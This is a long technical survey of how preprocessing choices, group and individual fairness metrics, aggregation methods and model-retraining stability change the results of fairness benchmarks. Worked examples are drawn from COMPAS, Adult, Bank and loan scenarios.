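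Suppose a developer picks the model that ranks first of 13 on one version of the dataset, six places better than the average rank of 7. If ranks on this version and another are roughly linearly related, the model's expected lead over the average on the other version is six places times the correlation. For F1 score, that is about 4.5 places, so the model should come second or third. For equalized odds, it is a quarter of a place, which is hardly better than picking a model at random. One model was the second-fairest on one version and the second-least fair on another.

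Preprocessing in the narrow sense cannot explain all of the disagreement. Some versions have different sensitive attributes, and a model that treats age groups alike may not treat married and single customers alike. Chance also lowers the correlation. In the screen by Han and colleagues, the disparity by age on Bank varied widely between runs, so two sets of splits of the same version might also produce different rankings. Simson, Fabris and Kern do not report that comparison, which would have shown how much of the disagreement was noise.

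The stability of the rankings also depends on the metric. The formula in their appendix covers only the gap in true positive rate, which is calculated from the few customers who signed up. Rankings by demographic parity difference, which uses everyone in the test set, were more stable. But when they repeated the experiment with the algorithms from the comparison by Friedler and colleagues, most of them designed for fairness, the fairness rankings were again unstable. Whatever the mix of causes, a fairness ranking on one paper's version of Bank is poor evidence of how the same algorithms would rank on another paper's version.

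### Why researchers merge groups, and what it costs

The best reason for merging groups is that some are very small. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) points out that ProPublica's file has only 32 Asian and 18 Native American defendants. A 30% test set would contain about five Native Americans. If a model labeled half of all Native American defendants high risk, the rate measured on those five would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern mention other motives for dropping small groups in *One Model Many Scores* (2023), including privacy, unreliable data and convenience.

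Researchers also change datasets because some methods accept only two groups. For their experiments with FairGround, Simson and colleagues reduced every dataset to two groups so that all seven interventions could run. But nine of the ten methods that Defrance and colleagues tested could handle more than two categories. A benchmark that includes one restricted method should not have to simplify the data for all the others.

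Merging groups can hide a disparity completely. Say a bank approves 500 of 1,000 white applicants, 30 of 100 Black applicants and 70 of 100 Asian applicants. If a researcher merges the last two groups into "non-white", both groups have a selection rate of 50% and the gap is zero. With the same decisions, the gap is 20 points if the researcher deletes the Asian applicants instead, and the largest gap is 40 points if all three groups stay separate.

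Defrance and colleagues measured this effect on ACSPublicCoverage, using a model with no fairness intervention. They calculated how far each group's average score was from the overall average, as a proportion of the overall average. The largest deviation was 0.046 with two groups, 0.17 with several attributes considered side by side, and 0.48 with intersections of attributes, such as Black women. Part of this rise is automatic, because the maximum tends to increase with the number of groups, and small groups vary more by chance. Even so, the results show that fairness scores based on different groupings cannot be compared.

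Even the original categories may be too broad. According to *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), Movva and colleagues found that the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) objects to treating racial groups as interchangeable values of a variable, because this obscures the particular oppression that each group faces. On this view, an "other" category is especially hard to defend, since it may combine groups that have only their small size in common.

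Using finer categories does not add data, and no method can precisely estimate an error rate from five people. Simson, Fabris and Kern recommend that researchers keep small groups and report the uncertainty of their scores. If a benchmark merges groups, it should at least publish the size of each original category so that readers can see who is in the merged group.

### What a standard pipeline can fix

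A standard pipeline is shared software that prepares every dataset by the same written rules. Two unrelated tools of this kind are called FairPrep, so a tool's name can be as ambiguous as a dataset's. The one by Schelter and colleagues runs its steps in a fixed order: optional resampling, handling of missing values, feature transformations, any pre-processing intervention, then training. It calculates the statistics for these steps from the training data alone. If researchers fill in missing incomes with an average that includes the test applicants, information about those applicants leaks into training.

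FairPrep, by Oldfield and colleagues, reads its experiments from a configuration file and reports label counts before and after each pre-processing intervention. The counts showed that learned fair representations, a method that re-encodes records to conceal group membership, cut the number of positive labels in COMPAS from 2,795 to 161 and made all 1,000 labels in German Credit positive. This left little or nothing to predict, but fairness metrics alone would have hidden the failure because the gap between groups almost disappeared.

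FairGround's software has a documented default for each preprocessing choice. For example, it fills missing numbers with the median and keeps only some of the columns. Simson and colleagues stress that these defaults are not correct in every case and that users can change them.

A serious objection to using one fixed pipeline is that identical preparation can favor some methods. Schelter and colleagues showed this with feature scaling, which brings numerical features to a common range. On a dataset of 118 firefighters' promotion results, decision trees did equally well with and without scaling, but logistic regression without scaling often had an accuracy below 50%. A benchmark that skipped scaling would make interventions look bad because they used logistic regression. Similarly, reducing all data to two groups removes the advantage of a method designed to handle more than two.

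Defrance and colleagues handle the problem of groups by measuring bias separately for each format and, where possible, setting up each method for that format. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern go further with a "multiverse analysis", which repeats one task under every combination of plausible options. On ACSPublicCoverage, nine decisions gave 61,440 combinations, and the equalized odds difference ranged from 0 to 1. Tiny groups probably account for some of this range, because the metric used the largest gap between any two racial groups and the smallest group made up 0.01% of the data.

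The most influential choices were the decision threshold and whether the training and test sets were split to have equal shares of labels or groups (stratification). Neither choice changes any records. Few benchmarks could run 61,440 pipelines for every intervention, but they may not need to. A random 1% of the combinations gave almost the same estimates of which choices mattered most, with a mean correlation of 0.996. A reasonable compromise is to publish one default pipeline and repeat the comparison on a random sample of alternatives.

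### A minimal specification

A stranger should be able to rebuild the data from about a page of text and a script. The page needs to contain:

1. The source, exact file name, version and download date, with the number of records in the untouched file.
2. Every row filter, in order, with the number of records left after each one.
3. The target column, the rule or threshold that makes it binary, and which value counts as positive.
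4. The original sensitive column, the group to which each of its values belongs, and the original size of each category.
5. The full list of features, including whether the model sees the sensitive attribute.
6. The treatment of missing values, the encoding and the scaling, with a statement of which statistics come from the training data only.
7. The proportions of the split, any stratification and the seeds.
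8. The number of people in each combination of group and label, for the training, validation and test parts.

The script should start from the original file, even if the researchers also share the prepared data, because prepared data do not show how they were produced. Rules for groups need exact boundaries. In the Bank papers, one definition separated customers "under 25 or over 60" from the rest, while another grouped those "at least 25 and under 60", so customers aged exactly 60 changed groups. The counts in items 2 and 8 make such errors easy to find. Someone who expects 6,172 COMPAS defendants and gets 5,278 knows before training any model that a filter differs.

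## Group fairness metrics and how the choice changes the result

Two teams can prepare a dataset identically, train the same model and still disagree about whether the model is fair, because they use different fairness metrics. Group metrics compare a rate, such as the share of people approved, between groups, while individual metrics compare how the model treats similar people. Most group metrics come from five criteria, and no realistic model can meet all five when the groups have different base rates.

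### Five criteria and the claims behind them

In the formulas below, Y is a person's true label, Ŷ the model's decision, S the model's score and G the person's group. A value of 1 marks the positive class. The selection rate of group a, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a), is the probability that a member of the group receives a positive decision.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).

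Demographic parity rests on the claim that each group should get its share of favorable decisions, whatever the recorded labels are. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes it as well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require proportionate selection, but hard to justify for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

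P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).

Equal opportunity requires that people who qualify for the favorable outcome have the same chance of getting it in every group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates among people with a negative label (Y = 0), based on the idea that people who behave alike should be treated alike.

Chouldechova shows how a gap in false positive rates can lead to unequal sentences. Suppose a "high risk" label raises a defendant's sentence from a minimum to a maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups is then the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If the label adds 12 months and the gap is 0.2, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate serve 2.4 months more on average.

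Predictive parity requires equal precision, the share of positive decisions that turn out to be correct:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b).

This means that a positive decision is equally reliable for every group. Calibration within groups makes a similar demand of every score *s*:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s.

In each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 should have a positive label. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that otherwise a decision-maker would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Chouldechova's definition is weaker because it requires only that the share of positive labels at each score be the same in both groups, not that it equal the score.

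A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated and everyone above the approval threshold scores either 0.6 or 0.9. Precision is then 84% in a group where 80 of 100 approved people score 0.9, but 66% in a group where only 20 of 100 do.

The names of these criteria do not specify which class is positive, so two papers could report "equal opportunity on COMPAS" and compare different defendants. Chouldechova treats reoffending as positive, while *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats *not* reoffending as the favorable label. Its equal opportunity difference therefore compares defendants who did not reoffend, and equals Chouldechova's gap in false positive rate.

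### One model, several results

Suppose a bank's model decides on 1,000 loan applicants, and the bank knows who would repay. The counts are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | |
| Would repay | 400 | 60 | |
| True positives | 320 | 42 | |
| False positives | 40 | 14 | |
| Selection rate | 45% | 28% | 17 points |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
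| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Precision | 88.9% | 75% | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy | 85% | 84% | 1 point |

The model has equal false positive rates and nearly equal accuracy across groups, but it fails demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Sampling error could explain some of the gap in true positive rate, since only 60 people in group B would repay. The table cannot show whether the model is calibrated, because it contains decisions rather than scores.

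Even one criterion can produce several numbers. The equalized odds difference is 10 points here if it means the larger of the two gaps, and 5 points if it means their average. Chen and colleagues use another version, the average odds difference:

|½ [(TPRₐ − TPR_b) + (FPRₐ − FPR_b)]|,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in this formula. If group A had rates of 85% and 10%, and group B had 75% and 20%, the model would make more errors of both kinds in group B, yet the average odds difference would be zero.

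### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova derives an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR,

where p is the base rate and PPV is the precision. In the example, group A gives 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10, and group B gives 0.429 × 0.333 × 0.7 = 0.10. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. To match group A's precision and true positive rate, group B would need a false positive rate of 4.3%. Predictive parity and equalized odds are therefore incompatible when base rates differ, except for a model that makes no false positives or no true positives at all.

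In the public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, the two sides used different fairness metrics. ProPublica found that COMPAS had labeled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both findings on 6,150 defendants. In ProPublica's file, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. Because these base rates differ, a tool that meets Northpointe's criterion cannot also meet ProPublica's. Barenstein later showed that the file overstates reoffending, but the two criteria conflict whenever base rates differ.

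Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people with a positive label, and equal average scores across groups for people with a negative label.

The reason takes a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of positives and *y* that of negatives, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

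p = p*x* + (1 − p)*y*, which gives *y* = [p / (1 − p)] (1 − *x*).

For group A, with a base rate of 50%, this means *y* = 1 − *x*. For group B, with 30%, it means *y* = 0.43(1 − *x*). Both equations can hold only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores arise, so it also applies to human judges. Kleinberg and colleagues extend it to approximate fairness: a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. If the base rates differ by only a point or two, the conflict may be too small to matter.

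*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that passing any finite list of criteria, however long, cannot certify fairness. If the groups' data differ at all, some criterion outside the list will fail, even with equal base rates. But the failing criterion may be a comparison nobody has a moral reason to care about, since the theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as unfairness.

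The theorems still allow some combinations. If the bank approved 48 repayers and 42 defaulters in group B, both the selection rate (45%) and the true positive rate (80%) would match group A's. The drawback would be a false positive rate of 30% and a precision of 53%.

### Judging a method by its own target

These results mean that some losses are unavoidable in a benchmark that scores every method on every metric. Suppose three interventions each meet a different criterion by changing only group B's threshold. The last four columns give the gaps between the groups in percentage points.

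| Target | True positives in B | False positives in B | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 42 | 14 | 17 | 10 | 0 | 13.9 |
| Demographic parity | 54 | 36 | 0 | 10 | 15.7 | 28.9 |
| Equal opportunity | 48 | 21 | 10.5 | 0 | 5 | 19.3 |
| Predictive parity | 32 | 4 | 27 | 26.7 | 7.1 | 0 |

Each intervention reduces the gap it was designed to reduce, but makes at least two others larger than the baseline's. If the benchmark averaged the four gaps, the intervention for equal opportunity would have the smallest average (8.7 points), followed by the baseline (10.2) and the interventions for demographic parity (13.7) and predictive parity (15.2). The intervention for equal opportunity would rank first only because of which metrics were averaged, and adding a second metric based on selection rates could change the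 order.

A debiasing technique can improve one fairness metric and worsen another. Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, tested 22 debiasing techniques on five image classification tasks, with 16 runs of each technique and seven bias metrics. Of the 154 combinations of technique and metric, 103 improved on the baseline, but 15 of the 22 techniques made at least one metric worse. For example, two techniques for CelebA reduced the gap in false positive rate that they targeted but increased bias amplification, which roughly measures how far a model exaggerates the link between group and label in its training data.

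All 15 techniques did badly on bias amplification, so the count may depend heavily on including that metric. The seven metrics also derive from only three fairness conditions, so a simple tally counts some failures more than once. One technique improved all seven metrics with no loss of accuracy, which shows that conflict was not inevitable.

Researchers should therefore first check whether a method met the criterion it was built for, and compare it with other methods that have the same target. Scores on other metrics are still worth publishing as side effects. A developer who needs equal opportunity has good reason to reject a method that achieves only demographic parity, but that does not mean the method failed at its own target.

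### From many groups to one number

A benchmark usually reduces the groups' rates to one figure. With two groups, the main choice is between a difference and a ratio. In the screen by Han and colleagues, the gap in selection rate was about 17 points for both Adult by gender and COMPAS by race. But the ratio of the lower rate to the higher was 0.33 on Adult and 0.62 on COMPAS, because Adult has lower selection rates. The choice can also affect whether an intervention appears to reduce the disparity. If the bank halved both groups' selection rates, to 22.5% and 14%, the difference would fall from 17 points to 8.5, while the ratio would stay at 0.62.

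The ratio of two groups' selection rates becomes unstable when the rates are close to zero. Suppose a model selects 2% of a large group and 1% of a small one, which is 2 people out of 200. The ratio is 0.5, but selecting one more person from the small group raises it to 0.75, and a second raises it to 1. The difference between the rates changes by only half a percentage point each time. The ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. If the researcher counts rejections instead, the original rates become 98% and 99%, and the ratio is 0.99.

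The best-known ratio is the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies it by treating a selection procedure as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. The bank's model would fail this test, with a ratio of 0.62 and a z-statistic of 4.4, well above the usual cutoff of 1.96. Researchers sometimes turn the rule into a limit of 0.2 on the difference between selection rates, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) does in describing current practice. The same model would pass under that limit, because its difference is 0.17.

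The four-fifths rule's legal standing is now uncertain. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026) at the US Justice Department concluded in June that the EEOC guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that even without the guidelines, employers will remain liable for neutral policies that disproportionately affect a protected group. A benchmark that uses 0.8 as a cutoff therefore needs a justification beyond the number's legal status.

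With more than two groups, many researchers report the largest gap between any two. Chance inflates this figure. Suppose a model approves every group at a true rate of 50%, and the test set has 20 people per group, so that each measured rate has a standard error of about 11 points. The expected largest gap is about 13 points with two groups, 23 with four and 34 with ten, even though the true gap is zero. With 200 people in each of ten groups, the expected gap is still about 11 points. Researchers can estimate the gap expected from chance alone by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the gap each time. For true positive rates, they should shuffle only among people with a positive label.

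Multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population reduces the influence of small groups, but Ferrara and colleagues warn that this can hide severe unfairness to them. For example, if a group makes up 2% of the population and has a gap of 50 points, its weighted gap is only one point.

They propose a significance test for each group instead, with a small-sample method where needed. They also calculate when a group is too small to test. If a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group in which it refuses everyone needs at least 35 members for the test to detect the difference. The chance of 35 refusals in a row at the general rate is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. The test helps decide which gaps to take seriously, but it cannot rank methods, because a group too small to test will pass whichever method is used.

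Another option is to report the worst-off group's rate, such as the lowest true positive rate. This shows how well the model works for that group, but not how far the group is behind the others. With many groups, noise also makes the lowest measured rate too low on average, just as it makes the largest gap too high.

### What pooling can hide

Combining decisions before comparing groups can hide disparities. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Its recommendations could look fair when averaged over both kinds of job.

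Bommasani and colleagues found something similar in about 4.2 million real applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All were screened by one company, pymetrics, which scores applicants on online games. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and white applicants, is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

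They then tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. Of the 772 positions with usable results for Black applicants, 10.6% had an adverse impact on them. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of 883 positions and 14.7% of applications. Pooling by occupation hid nearly all of this, since the average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

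With so many tests, some positions would fail by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this by limiting the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would have been 17.6%. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups, and those who did may not be typical.

Pooling the stages of a process can also hide disparities at individual stages. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, reports that women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, with no statistically significant disparity. When the auditors examined the stages separately, including keyword choices, filtering and shortlisting, they found five disparities.

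A benchmark would make the equivalent mistake by combining the predictions for all US states in Folktables, or by averaging gaps with opposite signs across scenarios. It is safer to calculate the metric within each scenario and publish those results before any average.

### Decisions or scores

Selection rates and error rates depend on the decision threshold, which, as the multiverse analysis by Simson, Pfisterer and Kern showed, strongly affects fairness results. Score-based metrics avoid choosing one. Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions on average scores, for example, are a version of equalized odds without a threshold. For demographic parity, Han and colleagues use the area between the groups' cumulative distribution curves (ABCC):

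ABCC = ∫₀¹ |F₀(t) − F₁(t)| dt,

where F₀(t) and F₁(t) are the shares of the two groups that score *t* or less. Everyone above *t* would be selected if *t* were the threshold, so ABCC is the gap in selection rate averaged over all possible thresholds.

This average can be steadier than the gap at a single threshold. In the screen by Han and colleagues, the two measures had almost the same average for age on the Bank dataset, but the standard deviation was 4.3 points for the selection gap and 1.6 for ABCC. On KDDCensus, the larger relative of Adult, the selection gap by race was 1.4 ± 1.2 points, hardly distinguishable from zero, but the ABCC was 3.3 ± 0.2. The groups' scores clearly differed, but the differences rarely changed which side of the threshold a score fell on.

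A disadvantage of ABCC is that it weights all thresholds equally, including ones no one would use. It also doesn't measure the effect of post-processing methods that set a separate threshold for each group, because they change decisions without changing scores. If the model's output is a yes-or-no decision, a thresholded metric describes what happens to people. If a judge or loan officer will read the score, or an organization will set its own threshold later, a score-based metric is more informative.

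### Leveling down

A gap can close because the model serves the better-off group worse, which philosophers and computer scientists call leveling down. The bank could achieve equal opportunity by lowering group A's true positive rate from 80% to 70%. It would then deny loans to forty more people in group A who would have repaid, and no one in group B would gain. Raising group B's rate to 80% instead would give loans to six more people in group B who would repay. The equal opportunity difference is zero in both cases, but the lowest true positive rate of either group stays at 70% in the first case and rises to 80% in the second, so reporting it distinguishes the two interventions.

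Chen and colleagues report that two earlier studies found leveling down in image and language tasks. They tested eight interventions on 44 tabular data tasks and mostly did not find it there. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by a large amount, relative to its variation, in 22% to 88% of the tasks with one sensitive attribute. The advantaged group's rate fell by a large amount in 25% to 63%. Larger improvements in fairness came with larger increases for the disadvantaged group and larger decreases for the advantaged group.

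Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, which differs morally from leveling down because someone gains. They also tried applying the best method only to the disadvantaged groups. This kept most of the benefit without loss to the others and raised the overall selection rate by just 0.01 on average. But it requires the decision-maker to know and use each person's group, and it cannot work where the number of places is fixed. Whatever the metric, a benchmark should report each group's rates alongside the gap so that readers can see which group's rates changed.

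### Choosing the metric in advance

With this many defensible metrics, researchers who choose after seeing the results can usually find one that favors their method. To prevent this, they can fix the choice in writing before training any intervention:

1. Describe the decision, say which outcome is favorable, and identify who suffers from each kind of error. A "high risk" label harms a defendant if it leads to a longer sentence, but may help one if it leads to support.
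2. Judge whether the labels are reliable for every group. If they are not, consider demographic parity, which does not use them.
3. State the moral or legal claim in a sentence and choose the criterion that expresses it.
4. Decide between a thresholded and a score-based version, according to how people will use the output.
5. Write out the exact formula, including the positive class, the groups, their minimum size, and the choice of difference, ratio, worst group or largest gap.
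6. Check, on validation data, that the baseline has a stable disparity on this metric. If it does not, drop the scenario instead of looking for another metric.
7. List the secondary metrics, and say how much worse each may become before a method is unacceptable.

For the bank, the most serious unfairness might be refusing people who would repay. If its repayment records are reliable and the model makes the final decision, the primary metric would be the equal opportunity difference, and the benchmark would report the lower of the two true positive rates beside it. The bank might also limit defaults by requiring, for example, a precision of at least 65% in each group. Of the three interventions that changed group B's threshold, the one for equal opportunity would then win, with a difference of zero and a precision of 70% in group B.

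## Individual fairness metrics and the stability of decisions about one person

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, uses a case like the following to explain why some researchers prefer metrics that compare individuals. A college vets its majority-group applicants carefully, chooses its minority-group applicants by lottery, and admits the same share of each group. This satisfies demographic parity, but a hard-working student who lost the lottery could rightly complain.

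### Similar people, similar predictions

The standard definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome. For every pair of people x and y, it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

The distance d runs from 0 to 1 and measures how different two people are for the task. D measures how differently the classifier treats them. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between their probabilities of approval. D can be no larger than d. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. In an example from Fleisher, two college applicants have nearly the same grades and test scores, so d is 0.01. The model gives one a score of 0.9 and the other, who is from a less wealthy family, 0.7. The difference of 0.2 is twenty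 times the limit.

The condition suits probabilities better than firm decisions. If a bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5, applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 get opposite decisions, so D is 1 although the applicants hardly differ.

Datasets such as Adult contain no measure of how similar two people are, so a benchmark has to supply one. Dwork and colleagues expected this measure to be public, and imagined a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organization proposing it. They also considered its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to rate a small sample of pairs, although a sample cannot guarantee fairness for every pair. Fleisher warns that such judges may have systematic biases. Someone also has to settle moral questions, such as whether family wealth should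 count in admissions, before anyone can measure how similar two applicants are.

A common shortcut is to measure how similar two people are by the Euclidean distance between their recorded features, as in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026). Similarity then depends on preprocessing. With income in dollars and experience in years, a $100 difference in income counts for more than a 40-year difference in experience. Scaling the features changes which people count as similar, but it doesn't justify the choice of distance.

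### Nearest-neighbor consistency

Consistency compares each person's prediction with the average prediction for the *k* people whose features are most similar:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ|,

where n is the number of people and the inner sum covers person i's neighbors. With five neighbors, a refused applicant adds 0.8 to the outer sum if the bank approved four of them.

A model that refuses everyone or approves everyone has a perfect consistency of 1, so an intervention that pushes a model toward one answer for everybody will raise its consistency. Such uniform models also satisfy the Lipschitz condition. As Fleisher notes, a college that rejects every applicant treats similar people alike but still wrongs the capable ones.

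Consistency can also miss redlining, the refusal of service to whole neighborhoods. If a bank refuses everyone in one district and address is a feature, most applicants' nearest neighbors may live in the same district and get the same answer. *iFair* (2018) leaves out protected attributes when it looks for neighbors, but that does not remove the address.

Zhao and Ng (2026) show in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* that comparing a person's score with the average of their neighbors' scores can hide differences. Someone with a score of 0.5 and two neighbors at 0.2 and 0.8 matches the average but neither neighbor. They count only neighbors within a set distance, so a person with nobody in range automatically gets a perfect result. They therefore report how many people have at least one neighbor in range. Using a fixed number of neighbors, such as five, avoids empty neighborhoods,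 but in a small test set the five nearest people may not be similar at all.

Even the formula varies between sources. *iFair* averages the differences from each neighbor, which gives the same result for yes-or-no decisions but not for scores. The person at 0.5, for example, would have a difference of 0.3 instead of zero. The current AIF360 documentation gives the formula above, but an older version has the sum of the neighbors' predictions where the average should be. Under the older formula, taken literally, a model that approves everyone has a consistency of 0.2. A benchmark should publish the formula that its code computes.

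### The generalized entropy index

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, avoid the need for a distance between people. They borrow indices that economists use for income inequality and assign each person a benefit,

b = ŷ − y + 1.

The benefit is 0 for a person wrongly refused, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for a person wrongly approved. If μ is the mean benefit, the generalized entropy index is

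GE(α) = [1 / (nα(α − 1))] Σᵢ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1],

for any α except 0 and 1. At α = 1, the index becomes the Theil index, (1/n) Σᵢ (bᵢ/μ) ln(bᵢ/μ). Zero means that everyone gets the same benefit.

The table applies both indices to the 200 loan applicants from the first confusion table, half of whom would repay.

| Decision rule | Accuracy | GE(2) | Theil index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 78.5% | 0.113 | 0.160 |
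| Approve everyone | 50% | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Refuse everyone | 50% | 0.500 | 0.693 |

By either index, approving everyone is fairer than using the model, although half of the borrowers would default. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the fairest classifier by their measure can be far less accurate than the best one available.

The index splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Speicher and colleagues found that interventions that reduce inequality between groups can increase inequality within them. But the between-group part can be small even when selection rates differ widely, because wrong approvals offset wrong refusals in a group's average benefit. In the loan example, the mean benefit is 0.98 for older applicants and 0.97 for younger ones. Inequality between the groups makes up about 0.01% of GE(2), while their selection rates differ by 21 percentage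 points.

For yes-or-no decisions, the index depends only on how many people the model wrongly approves and wrongly refuses, so it doesn't measure whether similar people got similar decisions. It also assumes that each label is the outcome the person deserves, so biased labels distort it.

### Changing only the sensitive attribute

A flip test changes a person's recorded sex or race, leaves everything else the same and checks whether the decision changes. The benchmark result is the share of people whose decision changes. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2023) uses "individual fairness" to mean that the decision stays the same, but says this definition may be too narrow.

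A model that does not use the protected attribute as an input automatically passes a test that changes only that attribute, even if the model relies on proxies. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) describes a hiring model that uses hair length and work experience, both of which correlate with gender. The method pairs each woman with a man so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, then examines the pairs that receive different decisions. This can expose proxies, but it requires choosing a distance measure, and it does not prove that gender caused the difference.

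Flip tests also penalize interventions that use the attribute to close a gap, such as group-specific thresholds. If a bank approves older applicants above 0.50 and younger ones above 0.45, flipping the age group will change the decision for everyone with a score in between.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness*, deals with proxies by also changing whatever the attribute causes. For a person with features x and attribute a, it requires

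P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every alternative value a′. U stands for unrecorded background factors. The calculation first infers U from the person's data, then changes A, and finally works out the new features and prediction.

In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. One racial group also prefers red cars but is no more aggressive or accident-prone. Suppose a driver's red-car preference score X equals aggressiveness U plus A, where A is 1 for this group and 0 for others. A driver in the group with U = 2 has X = 3, but would have X = 2 outside the group. The table compares two ways for an insurer to set this driver's premium.

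| Premium | Flip test: A becomes 0, X stays 3 | Counterfactual: A becomes 0, X becomes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 × X | $300 stays $300: pass | $300 becomes $200: fail |
| $100 × (X − A) | $200 becomes $300: fail | $200 stays $200: pass |

The two tests give opposite results for both premiums. The counterfactual result is more convincing here because the second premium depends only on aggressiveness, but that result relies entirely on the assumed causal model. Kusner and colleagues call such a model a strong assumption. Black and colleagues add that an accurate one may be unavailable and an inaccurate one can be misleading.

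How much counterfactual fairness adds to group metrics is also uncertain. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt (2022) argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. In tests on several datasets, two simple algorithms did better than three designed for counterfactual fairness.

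### Would retraining change the decision?

A developer can compute all of these metrics for a single trained model, but measuring stability requires training the model again and checking whether each person gets the same decision. Two models can have identical group gaps and still give many people different decisions. For example, if each model approves 48 of the 60 older applicants who would repay, and no applicant is refused by both, the decision for 24 applicants depends on which model the bank uses.

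Ambiguity is the share of people who do not get the same decision from every model in a set of similarly accurate models. Self-consistency is the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If B₀ of B models refuse the person and B₁ approve, the estimate is

SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

With 101 models, self-consistency is 1 for a unanimous decision, 0.80 for a split of 90 to 11, and about 0.5, its lowest possible value, for a split of 51 to 50. Ambiguity is the same for both splits because it measures only whether any models disagree. It also rises with the number of models. If each model independently has a 5% chance of refusing a certain applicant, the chance of at least one disagreement is 40% with 10 models and 99% with 100. Expected self-consistency is 0.905 in both cases, so it is better for comparing studies that use different numbers of models.

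Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured self-consistency on several common datasets. For each of ten train/test splits, they drew 101 random resamples of the training data, trained a model on each, and tested all the models on the same people. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 18% of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so the models were almost evenly split on the decision. In Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but decisions were less stable for men than for women.

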